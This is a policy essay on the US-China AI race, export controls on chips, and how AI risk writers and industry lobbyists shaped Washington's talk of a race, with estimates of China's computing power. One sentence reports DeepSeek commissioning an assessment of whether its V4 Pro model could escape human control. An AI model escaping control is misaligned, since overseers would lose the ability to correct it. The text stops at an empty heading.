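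In the earlier illustration, the controls gave safety researchers only about 3.3 weeks of careful work. If the campaign to keep America ahead also persuades investors and officials to hurry, and superintelligence arrives a month earlier as a result, those researchers lose about 4.3 weeks to gain 3.3. They come out ahead only if a week of work during the pause is worth at least about 30% more than an ordinary week. That is quite possible because, as Amodei argues, they would have the most dangerous models to study. The case for a lead therefore depends heavily on how its advocates talk about it.

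### Arguing on the hawks' terms

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks racing to superintelligence is a terrible idea. Yet his *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (May 2025) attacked the Trump administration for racing badly. The administration had withdrawn Biden's AI diffusion rule and wanted to sell large numbers of chips to Gulf states. Mowshowitz wrote that if America put winning the race first, the least it could do was "to try and actually win it".

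Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, called this "jumping down the slippery slope". He thinks that people who reason in abstractions see a bad outcome as inevitable, then feel almost offended when others don't move towards it. He illustrated this with the story of an engineer about to be guillotined. The blade has jammed for the two prisoners before him, and the crowd has let both go, but the engineer explains how to fix it. Ngo included *Situational Awareness* among his examples of this mistake. He asked why anyone who thinks racing is bad would correct opponents who are "shooting themselves in the foot", especially when the correction makes cooperation between countries harder.

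A reader called orthonormal defended Mowshowitz's reasoning. Mowshowitz believes that nobody should build superintelligence soon, and that this is a reason to restrict chip exports. His opponents believe that America should build it first. He can persuade them by showing that their belief also supports export restrictions, even though he doesn't share it.

This is a sound defence of what Mowshowitz wrote about chips, but not of the rest of his post, which also criticised the administration for failing to support nuclear power for data centres and for driving away talented immigrants. Supporting nuclear power and keeping those immigrants would speed up American AI development, and someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence has no obvious reason to ask for either. (Another reader pointed out that new reactors would arrive too late to matter if superintelligence is less than about eight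 years away.) Ngo's complaint therefore applies to part of Mowshowitz's argument.

Ruthenis then asked which American mistakes were worth correcting. He thinks releasing an American lab's model for anyone to copy is bad, because it speeds up others without slowing America. He thinks mistakes that slow only America, or everyone, are good. Selling chips abroad slows America and speeds up others, but he thinks even this may be good, because the buyers would use the chips less well or for something other than AGI. That judgement depends on what China would do with the chips.

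No one has measured what officials take away from arguments like Mowshowitz's. He hopes they will accept the policy and keep an open mind about the race. Ngo fears that every expert who argues about how to win makes winning seem like a more natural goal. *Situational Awareness* gives Ngo's fear some support. Aschenbrenner included many pages about the danger of losing control, but the commission's headline recommendation was to race.

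### Did the community misjudge China?

*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, a LessWrong post, accuses the rationalists of breaking their own rule that people should check their predictions against events. Its appendix collects confident statements about China and AI by prominent rationalists. In the discussion that followed, the post's writer said the narrow mistake was believing that the Chinese Communist Party was scared of AI. The writer worried more broadly that a community devoted to rationality was getting defensive instead of asking why it had been wrong.

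One reader agreed that the community should lose credit for misreading how a government would think, though he suspected that DeepSeek had relied on American labs' earlier work. The writer conceded that nobody could know for certain whether China was ready to pause.

This criticism weakens the case against the hawkish turn at least as much as the case for it. People who thought Beijing feared AI expected it to welcome a pause. If it doesn't fear AI, a treaty is less likely, and so is the self-restraint that Tegmark hopes China will show. The hawks are more vulnerable to a separate complaint, that they had very little evidence when they claimed China was racing towards AGI. Sharmake, a participant in the 2024 argument, compared the commission's report to the false alarm over Soviet missiles.

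Some critics think the hawks misread Beijing's goals. A commenter on *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, who claimed no expertise, thought that China's government cared mainly about its own security, its territory and its idea of the Chinese people. Beyond Taiwan, the commenter thought, it would want to dominate others only to the extent that it felt threatened by them. If so, telling Beijing that America intends to dominate the world with AI is likely to produce the behaviour that hawks fear.

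Ruthenis believes that China prefers to follow quickly and let others take the risks of invention, so it won't race for AGI unless American labs provoke it. He considers DeepSeek's work clever optimisation. A reader called sanxiyn disagreed, pointing out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in interviews that he wanted to overcome China's reluctance to innovate. They also argued over the design of DeepSeek's V3 model, which splits its work among many small specialist parts and uses eight at a time, while most similar models used one or two. Ruthenis answered that this made training cheaper without changing what AI could do.

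DeepSeek is a private company, so its founder's ambition to reach AGI shows only that somebody in China has that ambition, not what Beijing wants. The state's intentions matter more for a treaty, and people outside China have to infer them from its spending, its rules and what its leaders say. In 2024, China could probably catch up quickly, but nobody outside the country knew whether it would race, though both sides of the argument often spoke as if they did.

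### Careless talk about countries

In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the group run by Dan Hendrycks, wrote in its newsletter that the US and China had been competing for chips for years, and that China had made several efforts to keep its supply, including smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. A safety researcher called Oly objected to treating "China" as a single actor, since smugglers, private companies and the government had done these things for different reasons. The companies in the race also competed with others in their own country. He argued that Google cares much more about Microsoft's chips than about Alibaba's, and that Nvidia, an American company, had designed chips to get around American rules.

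Oly thought that this way of writing encouraged people to see two teams, which made them think less clearly and overlook agreements that would benefit both. He suggested writing that people and organisations in China had made these efforts. He saw the AI race, if there was one, as a race between companies, mostly American and British, and thought governments were about as likely to calm it as to inflame it.

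Oly received two good replies. One reader argued that he underrated governments, since Taiwan's had invited Morris Chang to found TSMC and provided half its starting money, and America's plainly cared whether Google or Alibaba got more chips. Another explained what people mean by a country's lead in AI: a company pays taxes and hires people where it is based, follows that country's laws, and may give its government something valuable in a war. Oly accepted that governments had influenced AI, but said that until then they had mostly used large economic measures and had not steered the research.

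He was probably right about 2023, and right that "China" shouldn't be the subject of a sentence about smuggling. Governments are now much more involved, so a sentence about what Washington or Beijing wants is often accurate. He has little evidence that loose wording causes conflict, and the Center for AI Safety doesn't fit his argument well. In 2025 Hendrycks co-wrote a strategy that opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, so the newsletter's wording hadn't committed his group to the commission's view.

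### What the disagreement depends on

In the forum argument of November 2024, Dickens wrote that pushing for an arms race was bad even if there was only a 5% chance that alignment was hard. Habryka explained that some people in AI policy would disagree because they think an AI with the Chinese government's values would be about as bad as an AI that escaped all control. If they also think China has more than a 5% chance of building an AI with those values, a 5% chance that alignment is hard isn't enough to stop them from racing. Dickens found this unreasonable, because China's values presumably include people being alive and mostly having good experiences. Habryka agreed, but said the opposite view was fairly common among effective altruists in policy jobs.

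A small formula separates the questions. Let m be the chance that people lose control of superintelligence and c the chance that China wins if they don't. Let b be how bad a Chinese victory would be, from 0 (no worse than an American one) to 1 (as bad as losing control). The expected loss is

m + (1 − m) × c × b.

Racing lowers c but raises m. The figures below are invented. The last column gives the value of b above which racing is better.

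| Belief | m if America holds back / races | c if America holds back / races | Race if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% / 20% | 40% / 10% | 0.36 |
| Racing adds little danger | 10% / 12% | 40% / 10% | 0.07 |
| Alignment is hard anyway | 50% / 60% | 40% / 10% | 0.63 |
| China is unlikely to win | 10% / 20% | 10% / 5% | Never |

Dickens and the people Habryka described differ mainly about b, which is a judgement about Chinese rule and how long a dictatorship with superintelligence would last. More evidence about AI won't settle that disagreement. Tegmark and Amodei differ mainly about m. One of Tegmark's readers noticed that both men could accept that permanent dictatorship is likely if people keep control of AI, and disagree only about whether people will keep control.

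The disputes about Beijing's intentions, including most of alesziegler's argument with the supporters of controls, are about c and whether a treaty is possible. In the last row, America shouldn't race even if Chinese rule would be as bad as extinction, because racing barely changes who wins. Someone who thinks China is only following has this reason to want America to hold back, even if they agree with the hawks on everything else. But if Beijing is set on winning, c rises sharply if America holds back, and the critics then have to rely on a high m or a low b.

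Ngo's quarrel with Mowshowitz and Oly's complaint about the newsletter concern how Americans respond to what experts tell them. The objection about spending the lead concerns what American companies and officials do when they are ahead. Better knowledge of China would not resolve any of these disputes. The critics also have a practical advantage, because they can study Washington and San Francisco much more easily than Beijing.

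## Who else promoted the idea of a race with China?

Defence contractors, technology companies and politicians of both parties promoted the idea of a race with China, and many of them started before the AI risk community had much influence in Washington. When Open Philanthropy launched CSET in 2019, American companies had already been citing Chinese AI for two years to win contracts or fend off regulation. The AI risk community made a narrower contribution, the idea that the race ends at AGI and that the first country to build it might stay ahead permanently.

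The fullest history is *When the Chips are Down* (2026), an unpublished paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu based her article in Transformer on it. The paper traces how technology companies talked about China in advertisements, white papers and testimony to Congress, and what policies the companies wanted. This method can show who promoted the idea of a race and what they stood to gain, but it is much less able to show whom they convinced, since officials had their own reasons to worry about China.

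The four have ties that give them some reason to blame Silicon Valley for the race rather than their own community. Open Philanthropy is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and it also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu works. Ó hÉigeartaigh studies risks from advanced AI at Cambridge. But Liu disclosed the funding, and she named CSET, RAND, Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner among those who spread the story.

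### Selling a race

In 2017 China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS then ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic describing a contest at least as important as the space race.

According to a New Yorker investigation described in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, from 2017 Sam Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When they asked for his source, he said, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

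Altman may have partly believed it. That year, Musk forwarded the article about Beijing's plan, and Brockman suggested that OpenAI might eventually become a government project. Either way, the head of an AI lab was telling officials about a Chinese race to AGI two years before CSET existed and seven years before a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

Mark Zuckerberg used the idea of a race to argue against regulation. When senators questioned him in 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data, he warned that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, says that industry and national-security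 figures also use the race to argue against antitrust and privacy rules.

Defence companies wanted the government to spend more. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that brought AI into warfare fastest would win. Alex Karp of Palantir, which supplies software to armed forces, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The companies may have been right that the Pentagon was slow to adopt AI, but they stood to profit from saying so either way.

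Eric Schmidt's commission, which included many people from the industry, gave these arguments official standing in 2021. Jason Matheny sat on it, so the AI risk community had some part in its report. But Wang and Karp could have written the report's main demands, which were for more research money, a larger Pentagon budget and closer ties with AI companies.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, describes a theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies were building technology that promoted the country's values and interests. Liu emphasizes Silicon Valley's role, but the companies were telling politicians something that many of them already believed.

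Some AI risk researchers objected early to describing AI development as a race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that this language could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Their paper came out a year before CSET opened and two years before its staff argued for chip controls, so the warning was available to advocates in the field who later adopted the language of a race.

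### Using the race against safety rules

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used the idea of a race with China to oppose SB 1047, a California bill. It was the first American bill that would have required AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, so it was one of the AI risk community's own proposals. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had written that a Chinese victory was the greatest risk of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Newsom said the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so the China argument may have mattered less than the industry's opposition.

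The argument had more obvious influence after Donald Trump returned to office. On his first day he revoked Biden's order on AI, and DeepSeek released R1. The next day Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

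Several of Trump's advisers had ties to the companies and investors making this case. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta and xAI. Vice President JD Vance had worked for Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. Thiel had been one of the AI risk community's first donors and DeepMind's first large investor, but by then he belonged to a different network.

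OpenAI also used competition with China to argue for policies it wanted. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the race as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. That July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which opened by saying the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. In the plan, the administration called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state laws on AI.

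By then Congress had debated a ten-year moratorium on such state laws, which the House passed in May 2025. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes a lobbyist who said that "a fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America in its race with China, and advertisements with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Evidently, many senators who wanted to beat China did not think that doing so required a ten-year moratorium.

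In the same article, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, goes furthest. He ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems and, using the AI risk community's own word, said that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

#### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order on the most powerful models, after officials became alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in software. Companies would have volunteered their models for government review 14 to 90 days before release, according to New York Times reporting cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). On 21 May, hours before the ceremony, Trump called off the signing. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in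 the way of that lead (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026).

Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* cites a Semafor report that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had pressed for the delay. Their companies did not immediately comment. If the report is right, three people with financial interests in AI persuaded the president to delay a voluntary scheme, and he publicly justified the delay by citing competition with China.

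Trump did sign an order within two weeks. It asked companies for up to 30 days of review, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). That maximum was two-thirds shorter than in the draft, if the newspaper had the draft right. The argument about China delayed the order and probably helped to weaken it, but fear of hacking was strong enough to bring it back.

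Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that when Trump rejected a slowdown that September, again because of China, his allies called the lab chiefs' concerns overblown or self-serving. Amodei had spent two years telling Washington that democracies must stay ahead, and Trump was now using much the same argument against him.

#### Do they mean it?

Chris Hyams, a former technology executive who sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI rules, calls the argument a "self-serving con" in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026). He points out that the administration that was warning of a Chinese threat had also reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China.

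Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports Krishnan's view that winning means getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. On that definition, selling chips to China can count as winning. Sacks adds that if Chinese AI runs on American chips, China has less reason to build its own. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported in June 2025 that he has also said there is "no question" that the armies of the future will consist of drones and robots run by AI. Someone who believes that should hesitate to sell chips to a rival army. The administration's position is coherent as trade policy, but it makes much less sense as a reason for Americans to go without safety rules.

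### Why the argument is so effective

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that talk of a race weakens regulation without anyone having to show that a particular rule is bad. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Once people accept this, every rule seems to help the enemy, whatever it does. Since both countries can reason this way, each gives up its own protections and both become less safe.

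Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries want to win, and asks whether deregulation helps them do it. He identifies three assumptions that would all have to be true. They are easier to compare in a small formula. Suppose a rule delays American companies by t months and lowers the chance of a disaster by d percentage points. Each month of delay adds k points to the chance that China wins, and b again measures how bad that would be, from 0 to 1, compared with the disaster. The rule is worth having if

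d > t × k × b.

1. Supporters of deregulation assume that a lead lasts, which makes k large. Abiri replies that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
2. They assume that rules slow companies down a lot, which makes t large. Abiri says that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty about who is liable.
3. They assume that safety rules do little for national security, which makes d small. Abiri answers that rules protect a country from cyberattacks and disinformation now, from engineered diseases in a few years, and from uncontrollable AI later. He takes this division into three periods from Amodei's 2023 testimony to the Senate.

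His case on the second assumption is the weakest, because much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules. Scott Alexander's estimate that the laws under discussion in 2025 would delay America by three to six days is more relevant. At six days, t is about 0.2. If a month's delay adds 1 percentage point to China's chances and a Chinese victory would be as bad as the disaster, the rule has to lower the risk by only 0.2 points, which almost any sensible test would do.

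The first assumption is harder to dismiss. If AI is about to take over AI research, a lead that used to disappear in a year might grow instead. If one month could decide who controls superintelligence, k might be 20, and the same rule would have to lower the risk by 4 points. The lobbyists against SB 1047 mostly talked about ordinary competition, in which k is small. People who believe one side could win suddenly and permanently have a much better argument against safety rules, and that belief came mainly from the AI risk community.

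### What did AI risk advocates add?

Zuckerberg was worried about market share, and the Pentagon's contractors were worried about weapons. Neither concern depends on AGI. AI risk advocates added the ideas that AGI might arrive within a few years, that it might then improve itself very suddenly, and that the first to have it could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination".

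*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the combination the "dominance doctrine". It finds parts of this doctrine in Aschenbrenner, Amodei, *Superintelligence Strategy* and a RAND paper on AGI and national security. It also quotes an Anthropic pitch to investors predicting that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards.

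They observe that people who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction largely agree with this doctrine about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become. The two groups disagree mainly about whether developers can keep control of the AI, so an official could accept the community's view of AI's power, dismiss its warning and decide to race. Many of the community's writers presented both the view and the warning, but they could not make readers accept both.

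Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* challenged this version of the race. Amadori and colleagues quote him listing its assumptions, including that AI can speed up AI research and that, past some point, the leader can keep or extend its lead indefinitely. He found it "plausible" that such a point exists, but he objected to the claim that the United States and China are already racing towards it, which he thought could come true because people believe it. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the fear of Chinese AGI to justify it.

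#### Where officials got it

Liu reports that the three ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT. She thinks Schmidt's circle, CSET, RAND and Amodei shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The contractors and lobbyists of 2017 to 2021 rarely used the phrase, which is good evidence of the AI risk community's influence. RAND also helped to make the subject respectable. Its AGI initiative and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned papers from security scholars for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). In one, Sarah Kreps argued that speeding up AGI could make the world more stable.

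Among officials, Jake Sullivan's views matter most, and his record is mixed. In 2022 he ran an exercise in the White House Situation Room on how an AI arms race with China might go, possibly including the arrival of AGI, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*. His staff then included several people from CSET. Later he described to PBS a world in which the first country to reach superintelligence would have "an enduring advantage". But he presented this as one of several possibilities, and said that many people, including the heads of major American labs, believed it.

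In January 2025, three days before he left office, Sullivan said in an interview that he was "not an AI doomer", but he also warned of catastrophe and urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which reported the interview, also said that Biden's senior officials had been unusually blunt in private that every move they made was meant to keep China from winning. Sullivan seems to have absorbed some of the community's caution along with its view of the stakes, though in private his colleagues talked mostly about the stakes.

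The heads of the AI labs also had their own access to presidents. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Altman told Trump, in a 25-minute call days before the inauguration, that the industry would reach AGI during Trump's term. A Washington official could easily have heard that AGI was imminent without meeting anyone from CSET or RAND.

In 2017 Altman told officials about a Chinese AGI project, and they concluded that he was making a sales pitch. Six years later many of their successors took the idea of a race to AGI seriously. By then ChatGPT had made AGI easier to believe in, and the AI risk community had helped place people in government who already thought it was coming. Nobody outside government can say with confidence how much each of these mattered. The memos that Sullivan's staff wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would help, because ChatGPT couldn't have influenced them.

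The change of president gives a rough test of how much the three ideas mattered. Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and several other Trump advisers also doubted it. They dropped the idea, but American leaders still talked about beating China, resisted regulation more strongly than Biden had, and loosened the controls on chips. So these leaders did not need the community's ideas to race China or to use the race as an argument against safety rules. The ideas mattered most to the policy of keeping advanced chips away from China.

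## What have chip controls and talk of a race done to China's AI effort?

The controls have left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have, but its best models are still only months behind America's. The controls have also strengthened Beijing's wish to do without American chips. Talk of a race has made Chinese officials suspicious of American plans to slow down, but there is little sign so far that it has made them race to AGI.

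### Is China racing to AGI?

The Chinese government's public plans are mostly about spreading AI through the economy. According to Liu's article in Transformer, the AI+ plan is the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, and officials left AGI and superintelligence out of it. The plan is about using AI across industries to raise growth and cope with demographic problems. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the government did cautiously promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI is also milder than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose" AI.

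Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the Communist Party has long asked "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals". He sees the AI+ plan as continuing officials' thinking from six years earlier. Liu adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

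Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, attributes the strategy to China's resources. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on ever larger models. But China has strong industries that produce plenty of data, and many mid-level engineers, all of which help to spread AI.

Her explanation is a problem for critics of the controls. If China isn't racing partly because it lacks chips, then its restraint is partly a result of the controls and might end if they did. Sheehan's account suggests otherwise, because the attitude he describes is older than the controls of October 2022. Both could be right, since Beijing may have seen AI as a useful tool from the start and then had little reason to reconsider when chips were short.

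The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said their companies want AGI, but these companies have invested far less in it than American labs. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to the research institute Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that making language models larger will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks an AGI would have to act in the physical world.

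There were signs of change in 2026. The Five-Year Plan mentioned AGI in passing. In September Beijing published a new version of its AI safety framework that added the risk of losing control of AI. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that AI able to improve itself will require international cooperation. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) also describes a change at Chinese companies. An analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 found that only 3.6% came with a safety report. Since then Tencent has published an 81-page report that includes tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek has paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

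A government that takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously must also take powerful AI seriously, which could make it more careful or more ambitious. Thorbecke notes that Chinese officials still publicly dismiss warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence as American fearmongering. China could have a secret programme that its public plans don't mention, but a secret race to AGI would need more chips than China has.

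### How much computing power does China have?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. Its figures imply that China had bought legally or made the equivalent of about 1.2 million more. The total, nearly 1.9 million, was 8–9% of the world's stock. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

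Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which American law generally allowed. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, got about 2.7 million when he included estimated access to Western data centres. A colleague got 2.8 million by working backwards from how much computing power China's AI services seemed to need, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* They didn't compare figures until both had finished, though the colleague admitted that his method involved a lot of guessing.

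The smuggling figure is the least certain part of the total. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways:

1. Researchers added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then allowed for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had noticed, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of it. This gave about 530,000.
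2. They multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each seemed to sell, and got about 700,000.

They combined the two and gave a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The assumption about detection matters most, and it rests partly on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power. Other evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The research group C4ADS (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips through trade and government records and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had probably acquired some of the chips directly.

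China's own factories can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output. But these chips are weak. Huawei's newest does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output will add up to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia will make. The Institute for Progress, in an estimate Feith cites on the Hudson Institute's website, puts Huawei's output at 1–2% of America's.

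Much of this weakness comes from the controls on equipment and memory. China can't buy the machines that print the smallest circuits, so its factories fit about half as many transistors in the same area as TSMC's do. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, and China makes very little of it. Huawei's main chip of 2025 used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, some of it smuggled and much of it stockpiled. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

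#### What the controls cost Chinese buyers

By a rough estimate, the limits on chip sales left Chinese buyers of Nvidia's weaker H20s with around 800,000 fewer H100-equivalents than their money would otherwise have bought. That is more than smugglers are thought to have supplied. The buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest smuggling case so far, $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers contained about 141,000. At that price, $18 billion would have bought about a million.

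This probably overstates the loss, because the servers in the smuggling case contained newer chips and the H20 is better at running models than its arithmetic speed suggests. But even with another 800,000, China would have had only about 12% of the world's stock. American companies' much greater spending therefore explains a large part of the gap. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have spent more, because their money would have bought better chips, and Huawei could have made more of its own chips.

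In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict how much computing power Chinese companies can rent. Companies will need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals roughly 750 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. If officials can enforce the rule, China could lose much of the computing power that makes up the difference between Epoch AI's total and ChinaTalk's.

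### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in computing power would suggest. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks.

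Scott Alexander estimated that having ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years. Epoch AI found that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, an advantage of just over seven times. By Alexander's rule, that should give America a lead of about 10 to 21 months. Either the rule overstates the lead or something else makes up for the missing chips. Chinese labs can learn from published research and from American models' answers. America's chips are also split among several rival companies, which use many of them to serve customers. OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for research in 2025.

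Neither estimate of the gap shows how much the controls have slowed China, for several reasons:

- Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Meta has released open models, and Alibaba has kept its most powerful recent model closed.
- The British tests covered two models and one kind of task.
- Outsiders can usually compare only released models. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months in 2026, so the real gap may be larger than the public one.
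- Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. Chinese labs were already behind when the controls began, and they could have caught up faster than they did.

These measurements also leave out scale. A Chinese lab that matches an American model four months later may still be unable to run as many copies of it. This matters more as companies use AI to do AI research, because a lab with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of its AI researcher. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint on China's AI progress". The figures on computing power support her claim, but they don't show how many months the controls add to America's lead. The three months assumed in the earlier illustration of that lead are a plausible guess.

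### How has Beijing responded?

Beijing has responded by trying to make its own chips and by discouraging companies from buying American ones. After Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again in 2025, China restricted imports of it. When the more powerful H200 followed, Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked it at first. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

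Given the choice, Chinese AI developers would probably have kept using Western chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that they would go on training their models on Western chips when they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Grey-market buyers have paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled chips, which suggests that the prediction was right. So Beijing is making its companies accept worse chips now in the hope of not depending on America later.

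Critics of the controls blame them for this, and Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national chip fund of about 140 billion yuan in 2014, a second of about 200 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. State support was therefore already growing before the controls, though it grew faster after them. The American restrictions on Huawei and SMIC in 2019 and 2020 had also shown Beijing that Washington could cut Chinese companies off from their suppliers.

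The controls seem to have changed the behaviour of Chinese chip buyers more than the government's ambitions. Before 2022, a Chinese company that needed AI chips had little reason to buy from Huawei. Now Huawei can sell every good chip it makes and spend the revenue on developing better ones. Without the controls, Beijing would still have subsidised chipmakers. They would have struggled to win customers from Nvidia but could have bought much better equipment, so it is hard to say whether China would be closer to self-sufficiency now.

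#### Minerals

China has also restricted exports of minerals that Western manufacturers need. Triolo, in The Cairo Review, counts these restrictions among the costs of the chip controls and mentions stoppages at electric-car factories. The timing supports him on gallium, germanium and antimony, because Beijing banned their export to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington extended the controls to memory chips. But Beijing began requiring licences to export several rare earths in April 2025, two days after Trump announced his tariffs, so that requirement was mainly a response to the trade war.

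The strongest example came that autumn, when Washington extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it and, ten days later, Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths. Within weeks both governments agreed to suspend these measures for a year. China had shown that it could make Washington retreat, a possibility that supporters of the controls had rarely taken into account.

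#### What Chinese officials and scholars say

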